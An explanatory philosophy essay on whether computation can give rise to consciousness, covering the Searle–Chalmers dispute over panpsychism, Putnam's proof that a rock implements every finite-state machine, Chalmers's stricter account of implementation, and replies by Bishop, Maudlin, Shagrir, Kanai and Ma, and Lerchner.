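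Chalmers accepted the first premise, as long as it meant that consciousness arises from the right organisation. He also accepted the third, since he thought that wherever there is causation there is information. The second, the double-aspect principle, was his own suggestion, but he wrote in the book that it was more likely wrong than right.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A knife cuts because of its shape, and everything has a shape, but only certain shapes cut. Similarly, perhaps only certain information makes something conscious.

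In May, Searle restated the argument with an extra premise, that anything with information would be conscious. This premise makes the argument valid, but it also makes the first two premises unnecessary. If everything has information and anything with information is conscious, then everything is conscious, whether or not consciousness has anything to do with functional organisation. The disagreement is therefore entirely about the new premise.

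Searle quoted the sentence in which Chalmers suggests that information has two aspects. Two sentences later, Chalmers writes that the step from physical information to experience holds "for at least some physically realized information spaces", so he had not asserted that it holds for all of them. He then asks which spaces these are, and leaves the question open until later in the chapter.

There he considered two ways of completing the principle. Write R(x) for "information space x is physically realised" and X(x) for "x is also realised in experience". The unconstrained version is

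∀x (R(x) → X(x)),

and the constrained version is

∀x ((R(x) ∧ C(x)) → X(x)),

where C is a further condition that somebody would have to discover. Only the unconstrained version implies panpsychism.

Chalmers considered several possibilities for C, but none satisfied him. The information that people consciously experience seems to be whatever is directly available for controlling their behaviour as a whole, but he thought this too vague for a fundamental law. He considered whether the information has to be amplified, so that a small difference has large effects, but plenty of amplified information doesn't seem to be conscious. He also wondered whether only certain kinds of causation count, such as active causation, which might rule out a thermostat that is staying in one state.

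Searle complained that if everything has information and some functional organisation, then these notions are too empty to explain consciousness. Chalmers replied that everything has mass too, but the notion of mass isn't empty. The amount of mass in the sun explains its powerful gravity. In the same way, a theory of consciousness would appeal to the specific information and organisation in a brain, which very few other things share.

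### How agnostic was Chalmers?

In March, Searle wrote that Chalmers had explicitly committed himself to absurdities, including panpsychism. Chalmers replied that he had explored the view and was agnostic about it. Searle called this the most astonishing claim in Chalmers's letter, and asked why anyone agnostic about conscious thermostats would spend a whole section describing their inner lives.

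Chalmers says that being a thermostat would not be very interesting, and that its three states might correspond to three extremely simple experiences. He compares them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, though even those experiences would be too rich. He also gives reasons for taking the idea seriously. Dogs and mice are probably conscious, and he sees no obvious place for experience to stop as we move down through fish and slugs to simpler systems. He finds it odd that a system with n elements could lack experience while one with n + 1 had it. And if experience is a fundamental property, he would expect it to be widespread, like other fundamental properties.

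Chalmers explained that all this was about the unconstrained version, whose consequences he was working out before he turned to the constrained one. In the book, he does say that he is considering both and that the question of panpsychism is open. Searle also quoted Chalmers as writing that thermostats are "really no different from brains here", but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In the manuscript, Chalmers was answering people who think that we understand thermostats too well for them to be conscious. His point is that if we understood brains completely, we could explain their workings without mentioning consciousness too.

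Searle also misread Chalmers's phrase "strangely beautiful". He thought it described a universe made of little bits of consciousness, an idea on which Chalmers was agnostic. Chalmers used the phrase for a universe of pure information with nothing underneath, and he raises two objections to that idea later in the chapter.

Chalmers was right that he hadn't endorsed panpsychism, but Searle wasn't far off about thermostats. In the manuscript, Chalmers says that there may well be a constraint on the double-aspect principle, but that thermostats might still satisfy it. He was more troubled by the possibility that his own brain contains many slightly different streams of experience than by the possibility that simple systems have some. A strict enough constraint would keep the principle from implying that rocks are conscious, but it wouldn't guarantee that thermostats aren't.

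### What the reductio refutes

At the end of his review, Searle said that Chalmers had provided a reductio ad absurdum of the combination of functionalism and property dualism. Chalmers objected that someone can accept both views and reject panpsychism, so the absurdity of panpsychism can't refute them. Searle answered in May that he had never claimed the two views logically imply his list of absurd consequences, only that these consequences emerged when Chalmers worked out the details. But he still maintained that Chalmers's premises, "taken together", imply panpsychism.

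Chalmers's premises imply that thermostats are conscious only if they include the unconstrained double-aspect principle. Someone who finds conscious rocks absurd can reject that principle and keep both property dualism and the law that the same organisation gives the same experience. Ordinary functionalists can also avoid the conclusion by saying that pain is a particular kind of organisation that thermostats don't have.

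Even against the unconstrained principle, Searle's argument is only as strong as our confidence that rocks and thermostats aren't conscious. Searle compared Chalmers to someone who finds that his premises imply 2 + 2 = 7 and decides that maybe it does. But in the same review he conceded that the idea of a conscious thermostat is not self-contradictory. He ruled it out on biological grounds, and Chalmers thought he was assuming the point at issue.

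Searle could make a weaker claim. Chalmers's law needs an account of which organisations come with experience, and if every good account included thermostats, anyone sure that thermostats feel nothing would have a reason to doubt the law. Chalmers's worry about n and n + 1 elements gives this some support, because it makes any cut-off look arbitrary. But the worry applies to biological theories as well as functionalist ones. Searle himself wrote that brains have the powers to get us over the "threshold of consciousness", and a biological theory would have to specify where that threshold is. One possible reply is that consciousness has no sharp boundary, just as baldness has none, but Chalmers doubted that this could be true.

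Searle also said that functional organisation exists only relative to observers, so we can find whatever organisation we like in a thing. This charge would be much more damaging if it were true. If a stone really had the same organisation as a conscious brain, then under the law it would have the same experiences, even without the double-aspect principle.

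## Why might a wall or a rock count as running every program?

Searle had made a similar charge about programs seven years before he reviewed Chalmers's book. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle asked what fact about a brain could make it a computer, and concluded that no physical fact could. He also remarked that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program. Putnam had gone further in 1988, offering a proof that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain kind.

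### Carburettors and computers

The address was about the view that the brain is a digital computer, which Searle called Cognitivism. He thought the Chinese room had already refuted Strong AI. But someone could agree that a program isn't enough for a mind and still think brains compute, in the way hearts pump blood.

Searle went back to Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine changes 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s on a tape, moves the tape one square at a time, and follows instructions about what to do under which conditions. A home computer has no actual 0s, 1s or tape inside it, only things that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Block had described circuits in which 4 volts counts as one symbol and 7 volts as the other, purely by convention. He added that such a circuit could be made of cats, mice and cheese, with a cat straining at its leash to pull open a gate. The cognitive scientist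 Zenon Pylyshyn suggested pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine.

Defenders of Cognitivism saw nothing odd in the same program running on different materials, since a carburettor can also be made of brass or steel. Searle replied that carburettors and thermostats have to produce certain physical effects, so nobody thinks a carburettor could be made of pigeons. A computer only has to be something to which we can assign 0s and 1s, and we can assign them to anything. He said this definition makes the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas digital computers.

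Searle made the same point that year in a letter to The New York Review of Books, adding molecules and beer cans to the list. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whose book review had prompted the letter, answered that a computer can simulate anything that obeys physical laws, but that this doesn't make the simulated thing a computer. We can use a computer to simulate an aeroplane landing, but we can't use a digestive tract to simulate aeroplanes. This is a good reason to doubt that everything describable in 0s and 1s is a computer.

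Searle's contrast also limits his argument. He used carburettors as an example when he explained functionalism in 1997. If functionalists define pain by its physical causes and effects, as engineers define carburettors, the argument about symbols doesn't apply to them. It applies to theories on which a purely formal pattern is enough for a mental state, whatever physical process we find it in.

### The wall and WordStar

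Searle argued that a wall also runs particular programs, beyond being a computer in some trivial sense. He said his wall was running WordStar because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any program that a brain runs.

Two things have the same formal structure, in this sense, if we can pair their states so that the paired states follow each other in the same order. A wall contains an enormous number of moving molecules, and Searle assumed, without proof, that some selection of their movements would match the word processor WordStar. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied a proof for any object with enough distinguishable parts. The proof lets the computer's memory registers change location.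 A register might be a patch of wall near the floor at one moment and near the ceiling the next, wherever the molecules are in the required condition. Copeland didn't think that walls run word processors, and he went on to criticise the account of running a program that the proof relied on.

Searle's wording also became stronger. In 1990 he said that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that runs it under some description. Write D(s, c) for "under some description, object s runs program c". The claim is then

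∀c ∃s D(s, c),

which is almost harmless, because an ordinary computer running WordStar is such an object. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he said it of *any* sufficiently complex object. If K(s, c) means "s is complex enough for c", this becomes

∀c ∀s (K(s, c) → D(s, c)).

This is universal realizability, and it is what Searle needs if an arbitrary large wall is to run whatever a brain runs.

Searle didn't insist on universal realizability, however. In the same address he said that a tighter definition of computation could probably block it, and that programmers and engineers saw it as a quirk of Turing's definitions. He mentioned unpublished work suggesting that a realistic definition would require a program's states to cause one another, and would require a machine that people can program and control. So anyone who uses Searle's wall to show that computational theories put minds everywhere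 is relying on a claim that Searle was ready to give up.

### "Syntax is not intrinsic to physics"

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation would not solve a deeper problem. Syntax is the arrangement of symbols, regardless of what they mean. A stone has its mass whether or not anyone is around, but a mark is a symbol only if someone uses it or treats it as one. Syntax is therefore observer-relative, as money is. Even if a definition excluded the wall and kept the laptop, Searle would say that the laptop manipulates 0s and 1s only because people interpret its voltages that way.

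Searle meant the Chinese room to show that symbols don't supply their own meanings. He assumed then that a computer really does manipulate symbols, but he later withdrew that assumption and said he should have seen the problem ten years earlier. Preston describes this as apparently Searle's only major change of mind on these issues.

Searle said he was not limiting which patterns scientists could discover. They might find events in his brain with the same structure as a run of vi, the text editor on his computer. But he compared this to finding chair-shaped objects in nature. We could discover their shape, but not that they were functioning as chairs, unless someone sat on them or regarded them as seats.

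The user of an ordinary computer interprets its symbols. Searle asked who the user of a brain is supposed to be, and accused cognitive scientists of tacitly imagining a homunculus, a little man in the head who reads the symbols. He thought that without one, a brain computes no more than a nail does. We could say that a nail computes how far to travel from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but that wouldn't help us understand hammering.

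If Searle is right about this, computation isn't everywhere. Nothing computes on its own, and the wall and the brain are in the same position. Observer-relativity therefore can't be what makes walls conscious. It supports a different argument against computational functionalism:

1. Whether something runs a program depends on an observer.
2. Whether something has experience doesn't depend on an observer.
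3. Therefore, having experience can't simply consist in running a program.

The second premise is hard to deny, since a headache hurts whether or not anyone interprets it. It also resembles Searle's 1980 demand that the difference between things with minds and things without them lie in the things themselves.

The first premise is weaker. Chrisley, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, distinguishes being interpreted from being interpretable. If somebody interprets an object as a certain computer, that is a fact about the person. Whether the object *can* be interpreted that way also depends on the object, provided we sufficiently restrict what counts as an interpretation. An object can be interpretable even if nobody interprets it, just as a key can fit a lock even if nobody tries it. Many things could be interpreted as a particular Turing machine with 25 states, but vastly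 more could not.

Searle concedes much of this in his remark about chairs. A computational functionalist could let him use "computation" only for patterns that people use, and say that minds depend on the patterns themselves, which scientists can discover. That answer fails if every wall contains the same patterns as a brain. So observer-relativity is a weaker objection on its own than Searle thought, and much still depends on whether universal realizability is true.

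### Putnam's rock

Putnam's proof appeared in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. A review in the London Review of Books predicted that people would mostly read the book as a denunciation of functionalism, a theory Putnam had named. Ian Hinckfuss had already suggested the basic idea in the 1970s, that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a person if we group its states suitably.

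Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite-state machine that has no inputs or outputs. His example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, going through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07. He let the physical system be anything, and Chalmers suggests a rock.

At any instant the rock is in some total state, meaning its physical condition in every detail. Putnam cuts its history into seven one-minute stretches. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, let s₂ be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. He then defines A and B by grouping these sets:

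A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock is in A whenever its total state belongs to any of the four sets in the first group. Reading A as "heating" and B as "idle" shows how odd the result is.

| Minute starting at | Physical state of the rock | Machine state | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | Heating |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | Idle |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | Heating |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | Idle |
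| 12:04 | s₅ | A | Heating |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | Idle |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | Heating |

The rock has no heater, and the machine it supposedly implements is simpler than a thermostat because it switches every minute whatever the temperature, like a timer. But we can also regroup the rock's states from the first five minutes, calling s₁, s₂ and s₅ "idle" and s₃ and s₄ "heating". The rock then goes through idle, idle, heating, heating, idle, which is the same sequence the real thermostat went through during the evening in the earlier example.

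The method also works for much longer runs. If a program for a human mind takes a thousand steps a second, it takes 420,000 steps in seven minutes. We cut the rock's seven minutes into 420,000 slices, match each slice with a step, and group together the slices that correspond to the same state of the program. Under this grouping, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order while lying still.

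All this assumes that the rock never returns to exactly the same total state. If its state half a minute after 12:00 recurred half a minute after 12:01, that state would belong to both A and B, and the rock would be heating and idle at once. Putnam argued that ordinary objects don't repeat a total state because signals from natural clocks, such as the changing gravitational pull of the solar system, always reach them. He didn't claim that this was a law of physics. Chrisley objects that the signals from two clocks could cancel out, and that some systems may flip between two conditions. His objection matters if the theorem is meant to cover everything, but it doesn't help much with the rock, because a rock that is steadily warming in the sun won't repeat a total state in seven minutes. A proof that covered only such rocks would still be troubling.

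Putnam also knew that B must do more than follow A, so he argued that the rock's being in A *causes* it to go into B. He took this sense of "cause" from mathematical physics. Given the rock's state, the conditions at its boundary and the laws of nature, someone with unlimited mathematical ability could work out what it would do next. He admitted that this notion is in some ways less reasonable than the everyday one. Suppose that, under the given conditions, either Smith drops a stone on a glass and his face twitches at the same moment, or neither happens. Someone could then predict the broken glass from the twitch as well as from the falling stone, but outside mathematical physics we would say that only the stone breaks the glass. Many of Putnam's critics have objected here that a rock must meet stricter conditions to count as running a program.

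### From every program to every mind

Putnam's result becomes an argument about minds when we combine it with the computational thesis. In the earlier notation, with s now ranging over ordinary objects and c over finite-state machines, the argument is:

1. Every object implements every computation: ∀s ∀c I(s, c).
2. Some computation gives a mind to whatever implements it: ∃c ∀s (I(s, c) → M(s)).
3. Therefore, every object has a mind: ∀s M(s).

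The argument is valid, because a rock that implements every computation implements whichever one the second premise is about. Searle's stomach was a counterexample only to the claim that *every* program is enough for a mind, but the rock also threatens the much weaker claim that at least *one* program is. A functionalist cannot avoid this by choosing a more complicated program, since the rock runs those too.

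The conclusion is also much harder to accept than a thermostat with three very dim experiences, which Chalmers almost accepted. If running some program is enough for a mind exactly like yours, then a rock that runs every program has such a mind, along with your neighbour's and a bat's, all at the same time. Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that your own brain would also have every possible mind in addition to the one you know about.

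As Shagrir notes, Putnam and Searle used this result as a reductio; neither believed it. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of mind. In his address, Searle said that we want to know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and that we learn nothing about this from being told the brain is a computer if Kansas is one too. He didn't say there that the wall would be conscious.

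But a reductio with two premises shows only that at least one of them is false, not which one. Putnam kept the first and rejected the second. One reason to do the opposite is that the first premise, that everything implements every program, has absurd consequences that have nothing to do with minds. Computer scientists work hard to find faster algorithms for factoring large numbers. Shagrir observes that if the premise is true, a rock is already running all of these algorithms, slow and fast, and solving the problem with each of them. That suggests the premise is mistaken about what it is to run a program. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, virtually everyone who writes about the philosophy of computation wants to avoid this premise, now known as unlimited pancomputationalism. Some philosophers still think the reductio can work with a weaker premise, and *Dancing with pixies*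 later tried to link Strong AI to panpsychism using a weaker version of Putnam's result.

### Inputs and outputs

As Putnam pointed out, his theorem covers only machines without inputs or outputs. Most programs people care about have both. WordStar responds to a keyboard and puts text on a screen. On Putnam's old theory, pain had to be connected to sensory inputs and motor outputs.

If anything can count as an input, including whatever is happening at the rock's surface at a given moment, the same method of grouping extends the theorem to programs with inputs and outputs. But if inputs and outputs must be of particular physical kinds, such as signals from eyes and movements of limbs, a rock doesn't qualify, so it has no mind and the argument for panpsychism fails.

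Putnam thought functionalists would still be in trouble. He imagined an object that, like a certain machine, receives the string "111111" at 12:00 and prints "11" at 12:07. We can group the object's internal states during those seven minutes, as we grouped the rock's, so that they match the machine's. By Putnam's standard, the object then implements that machine and any other machine that would have printed the same thing. Anything that behaves as if it had a certain functional organisation therefore has it, and functionalism becomes behaviourism.

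Chrisley gives the example of a program that calculates the paths of spacecraft. If someone runs it on three sets of figures, then on Putnam's view the program does not differ computationally from a list of those three inputs and their outputs. Functionalism was supposed to improve on behaviourism by taking account of what goes on inside a system, so losing this distinction would be serious even if no rock had a mind.

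Putnam's standard leaves out what a system would have done under other conditions. By that standard, the dummy thermostat from earlier implemented the real thermostat's whole table during the hot July, including the entry for switching on the heater in a cold room, even though it could not have switched the heater on with its contact glued open.

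## Can a stricter account of running a program exclude walls and rocks?

By Putnam's standard, a thermostat with its contact glued open counts as a working thermostat as long as the heater isn't needed. Chalmers proposed a stricter standard in his 1996 paper on rocks. He agreed with Putnam that a rock never repeats a total state, and he didn't object to odd groupings of states such as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", because he saw no objective way to tell natural groupings from unnatural ones. But he objected that the rock's states don't cause one another in the way a program requires.

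### Why a warmed rock does not go idle

Write f(p) for the machine state that we pair with physical state p. For Chalmers, a system implements a machine only if the following holds for every entry P → Q in the machine's table:

whenever the system is in a state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to enter a state q with f(q) = Q.

These are the strong conditionals described earlier, and they have to hold however the system got into p.

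Putnam's rock breaks this rule even for the transitions it does go through. A rock is affected by its surroundings, so a gust of wind at 12:03 could have put it into a state outside both groups. Putnam's imaginary mathematician could predict the rock's next state, but only if he knew what would happen at its surface during the next minute. Chalmers thought this was cheating, because it is no surprise that we can work out the rock's next state if we may specify everything that will affect it in the next minute.

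The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the transitions outside the run. Suppose it is in the same room as the thermostat on the evening when the readings were 22, 20, 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and we group its states by Putnam's method so that they match the thermostat's at each step. Those readings use five of the six entries in the thermostat's table once each, so the rock seems to have carried out nearly the whole table. The unused entry is for a thermostat that is already heating in a room below 19 degrees.

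But suppose the fourth reading had been 25 degrees instead of 20. The thermostat would have gone idle. The rock would have become warmer than it ever was that evening, so its total state would have belonged to neither group. We could add the warm states to the idle group afterwards, but Putnam's construction gives us no reason to expect the rock's state to fall in the correct group at the next reading.

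Critics of Putnam appealed to what would have happened in other circumstances, and he replied that such claims rely on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answered that his conditionals don't involve similarity. They require the transition to follow in all, or perhaps most, situations where the system is in the given state, however different those situations are from the actual one. He compared this to gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

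### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then showed that strong conditionals are easy to satisfy. A system needs only a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which has many settings and stays at whichever one it is put on. He proved that any system with both implements every finite-state machine that has no inputs.

Take a machine with four states and the entries A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. We can pair its states with the positions of the clock and the dial like this:

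| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

If the dial is at 1, the system alternates between A and B and never enters C or D. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone through C, D, A and B. Every entry in the table holds, including those for states the system never enters, because the clock always advances and the dial never moves. A larger machine may need more settings on the dial, but the method is the same. The clock must not run out, so Chalmers gave it an endless sequence of states, which he thought was not especially unrealistic.

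He also thought that most physical systems contain a dial, since the marks on a rock could serve as one. They probably also contain some reliable sequence, perhaps in patterns of radioactive decay. So a rock may well implement every machine without inputs after all.

Chalmers concluded that such machines are unsuited to describing a mind. Their states form a line that ends in a loop, or at best a few such lines. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could follow a sequence like that, but neither could have followed a different one if the world had been different. He thought a mind must at least be able to work in more than one way.

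Someone might object that a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed has a mind but no inputs. Chalmers answered that we can locate the inputs further in, at the optic nerve or the visual cortex. The person's brain would still respond in complicated ways if something stimulated it there.

### A machine that remembers its inputs

The clock and the dial can't implement the thermostat's table, because the clock advances the same way whether the room is at 18 degrees or 22. But Chalmers found that a system can implement the table if it keeps a record of all its inputs.

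A thermograph draws the temperature as a line on a roll of paper, so each history of temperatures leaves a different line. We can call the thermograph "idle" whenever its line shows a history that would have left a thermostat idle, and "heating" otherwise. With these labels, all six entries in the thermostat's table hold for the thermograph until the paper runs out. For example, if the next temperature is 25 degrees, the line will become one that we have already labeled idle.

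The thermograph still isn't a thermostat, because it doesn't control a heater. Chalmers's general result takes account of this. Any system with a dial and a memory of its inputs implements every machine that would give the same outputs in response to the same inputs. His example was a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives. With a dial and a memory added, it also implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers found this very counterintuitive, but he thought we had to accept it as long as we describe machines in this way.

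This no longer implies that minds are everywhere, since most things don't behave remotely like people, but it leaves functionalism close to behaviourism. If having a mind meant implementing the right machine of this kind, two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states, provided each carried a video camera and a dial. A giant table that listed an output for every possible series of inputs might also be conscious.

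### States with parts

Chalmers blamed the trouble on treating each state of a machine as a single item with no internal structure. Brains and computers have parts that affect one another, so he introduced combinatorial-state automata. A state of such a machine is a list of component states,

[S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ],

and the table gives the next value of each component, depending on the present list and the inputs. To implement the machine, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and those regions must affect one another as the table specifies.

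The number of transitions a system must satisfy grows very quickly with its number of components. Twenty components that can each be on or off have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Adding one input with two values gives 2,097,152 transitions, each of which specifies the next value of all twenty components. A thermostat has only six transitions to satisfy. Even the machine with twenty components is tiny compared with a brain, which has billions of neurons.

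The false implementations fail because each state has separate parts, not because there are many transitions. The system must also make the right transition if we combine the first part of one state with the other parts of another. A machine with a million unstructured states has just as many transitions, and a system with a memory of its inputs can handle those.

Suppose a system has three parts in states a, b and c, and each part keeps its own record of the inputs. After input I, the parts are in states aI, bI and cI. What the first part does next depends only on its own record. In the machine the system is supposed to implement, however, the first component's next value usually depends on the second and third components too. If the second part had started in a different state, the machine's first component should have taken a different value, but the system's first part would still have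 moved to aI.

Each part could instead record the states of all the others, so that a, b and c are all followed by abcI. That works, but the records become about three times longer at every step. After 100 steps they are about 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. The records grow faster with more components, and Chalmers calculated that such a system would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

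So no rock or wall that could actually exist would implement a complex machine in this way. Chalmers thought Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't run WordStar. Most systems implement several simple machines, so an observer can choose which computation to describe, but that choice doesn't determine whether the description is true.

Chalmers admitted that the definition was unfinished, because the exploding system satisfies it and he thought it shouldn't. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but didn't work this out. How much this matters depends on why computation is supposed to be enough for a mind. If it is enough because of a law of nature, as he believes, the exploding system isn't a counterexample, since it could never exist. If it is enough by logical necessity, the exploding system would have to have a mind too.

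Requiring a separate region for each component may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory. But we can't just drop the requirement, because Copeland's proof that a wall has the same structure as WordStar relied on letting the memory registers move from one patch of wall to another. One difference is that a computer keeps track of where its data has gone by using stored addresses, called pointers, while nothing in Copeland's wall keeps track of the registers. Chalmers suggested treating the computer as implementing a more complicated machine that includes the pointers.

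### Does the mapping do the work?

Another reply to Putnam comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve problems. To group a rock's states so that they match 420,000 steps of a program, we need to know what state the program is in at each step, which we generally find out by running the program on something else. Similarly, to tell from a thermograph's line whether it is "idle", we have to go along the line applying the thermostat's rules. All the computing is then done in making the mapping, and the rock contributes nothing. We can interpret a laptop's states with a fixed and fairly short codebook, so we learn the answer from the machine.

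This explains why nobody can use a rock to factor a large number, but it is less clear whether it rules out a rock having experience. A mapping can exist even if it is hard for us to compute, and whether someone's headache hurts presumably doesn't depend on how easily we can decode their brain. A computational functionalist who relies on this reply has to say that a system implements a program only if the mapping is simple enough, and explain why simplicity should matter to experience.

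### Can unused transitions affect experience?

Even if Chalmers has correctly described what it takes to run a program, experience may not depend on all of it. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replaced Putnam's claim that every open system implements every machine with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given machine on a given run. In a reductio he called Dancing with Pixies, he argued that this weaker claim was enough to refute computational functionalism.

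Bishop began with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. Its table has branches because the next position depends on the brake. But if the brake stays off, the starting position determines the whole sequence. Likewise, once we fix the evening's temperatures, the thermostat's table reduces to a single line of five steps, which the rock on the shelf also follows.

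Bishop then imagined a robot, R1, whose program gives it experiences. It looks at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. A second robot, R2, goes through the same computational states, but it gets them from an arbitrary physical system by Putnam's method. If strong conditionals matter, R1 experiences red but R2 experiences nothing.

Now we delete from R1's program, one at a time, the transitions that it never uses while it looks at the square. In the end its program is a single line of steps, like R2's. Bishop found it implausible that any of these deletions could dim the robot's experience, since each removes only a transition that wasn't going to happen anyway. He concluded that R1 and R2 have the same experience, and that if R1 is conscious then so is any open system.

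This is a variation on Chalmers's own fading-qualia argument. Chalmers objected that R1 is sensitive to its input, while R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replied by imagining a camera fault that makes R1's image memory show a red square whatever is in front of it. R1 will then report red every time, like a clockwork toy, but its program hasn't changed and is reading the same numbers as before. So its experience should be the same, much as a person might hallucinate red.

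But with the damaged camera, R1 would still say "green" if green somehow turned up in its image memory. Chalmers described the blind, deaf and paralysed person in the same way. The robot with the deleted transitions would say "red" whatever its memory contained. It also differs from Joe, the man halfway through having his neurons replaced, who was wrong about his own experience even though all his mechanisms worked. The robot's mechanisms no longer work, and it says "red" because it can't say anything else, so we needn't credit it with any belief about its experience.

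That robot also differs from a rock whose states we have matched with its own. Even after all the deletions, the robot has a memory and a processor that act on each other as the program runs, and the rock has no such parts. Bishop treats the two as equivalent because both go through the same sequence of states, but Chalmers denies that such a sequence is enough.

Bishop's argument still raises a difficulty, because it is hard to see how deleting one unused transition could change what the robot experiences now. Campero and colleagues list this among their fourteen challenges to conscious digital AI, summarizing it as the worry that computation involves counterfactuals in a way that consciousness doesn't.

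The philosopher Tim Maudlin had made a related argument in 1989. He imagined a machine called Olympia that goes through one run of a program by very simple means, with backup machinery that would take over if the input were different. Olympia satisfies the strong conditionals when the backup is connected but not when the connection is blocked, although everything that actually happens stays the same. Maudlin thought that blocking an idle part couldn't remove an experience, and he concluded that the mind isn't based on computation. Chalmers mentioned the argument only in a footnote, saying that such conditionals are part of what makes something a computation and that the argument needed a separate discussion.

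Kanai and Ma (2026) give a fuller reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. Intrinsic computational functionalism is their view that if experience depends on computation, it depends on computational structure that a system has because of its own causal organisation, and not on anyone's interpretation. For them, what a system would have done in other circumstances counts only if the part responsible is also active in what the system is doing now. Their example is a register that a system reads and writes at every step. Changing its contents would change what happens later, and the register also helps produce the present state. Olympia's backup is idle, so what it would have done doesn't count. A recording fails because changing one moment of it doesn't lead to the right changes afterwards.

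This handles machinery that someone has merely attached, but is harder to apply to an ordinary program. Suppose we changed a register in Bishop's robot from red to green. The register is active, but the instructions for saying "green" aren't, since the robot never uses them while it looks at a red square. If those instructions are idle, deleting them shouldn't affect what the robot experiences, and Bishop can keep deleting others like them. If they count because an active register would lead to them, then Olympia's backup might count as well, since some active part has to trigger it. Computational functionalists may have to accept that what a system experiences depends partly on abilities it isn't using.

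### Two machines in the same voltages

Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that rocks don't implement the complicated machines that might have minds. But he argues that one system can satisfy Chalmers's conditions for several complicated machines at once.

Shagrir's examples use logic gates, which are simple circuits that combine two inputs into one output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. In these examples, a voltage is low if it is below 2.5 volts, middle if between 2.5 and 5, and high if above 5. Shagrir describes two devices, P and S, that work as follows.

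| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Low | Low |
| Only one low | Middle | Low |
| Neither low, but not both high | Middle | Middle |
| Both high | High | High |

If we count only high voltages as 1, both devices are AND gates. If we count middle and high voltages as 1, S is still an AND gate but P is an OR gate. We have to use the same rule for every device, but a circuit that connects them in the order S, P, S, P still computes AND, AND, AND, AND under the first rule and AND, OR, AND, OR under the second. All the strong conditionals hold for both, and neither rule depends on the kind of odd grouping Putnam used.

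Shagrir argues that, with suitable devices, we could build a system that implements a machine sufficient for a mind and a second, equally complicated machine. If the second machine is also sufficient for a mind, the system has two minds. The system could also run the same machine twice in different states, so that one mind sees a red ball while the other sees a blue one.

Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter can have more than one mind. He gave the example of a future computer running two AI programs, and suggested that a mind belongs to a system together with one of the machines it implements. In Shagrir's system, however, the same voltages underlie both minds. If only one of the machines controls what the system does in the world, the other mind will be badly deluded about its surroundings and have no influence of its own.

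The philosopher Matthias Scheutz tried to tighten Chalmers's account by letting an accepted physical theory, such as circuit theory, determine how to group a system's states. Shagrir replies that functionalists can't choose a theory because it attributes minds to people and not to rocks, since they are supposed to be explaining what makes something a mind. In any case, Shagrir's devices pass Scheutz's test. A description with three voltage levels fully captures how they work, and both of the two-level descriptions follow from it. The complexity reply doesn't exclude them either, since moving a threshold is enough to switch from one machine to the other.

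This is a problem for anyone who thinks a system's physical structure always determines a single computation. But it implies extra minds only in a few specially arranged systems, so it doesn't revive the objection that computational theories imply minds everywhere.

### Does computation need a mapmaker?

Searle said that nothing computes unless someone interprets it. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, goes further and argues that the interpreter must already be conscious. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, calls this interpreter a mapmaker.

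Lerchner distinguishes two steps in a computer. A transistor settles at a stable voltage, which is a physical process that needs no observer. Someone, whom he calls the mapmaker, then assigns that voltage to one of a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. Lerchner calls this second step alphabetization and argues that physics alone can't supply it. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is physically real but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol. The mapmaker needs concepts to have symbols for things, and Lerchner thinks concepts come from experience. He concludes that computation presupposes experience and so can't produce it.

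He illustrates this with a device that steps through a sequence of voltages. The sequence can be decoded with one key as a melody, with another as the same melody backwards, and with a third as a stream of stock prices. Nothing about the voltages makes one reading more correct than the others.

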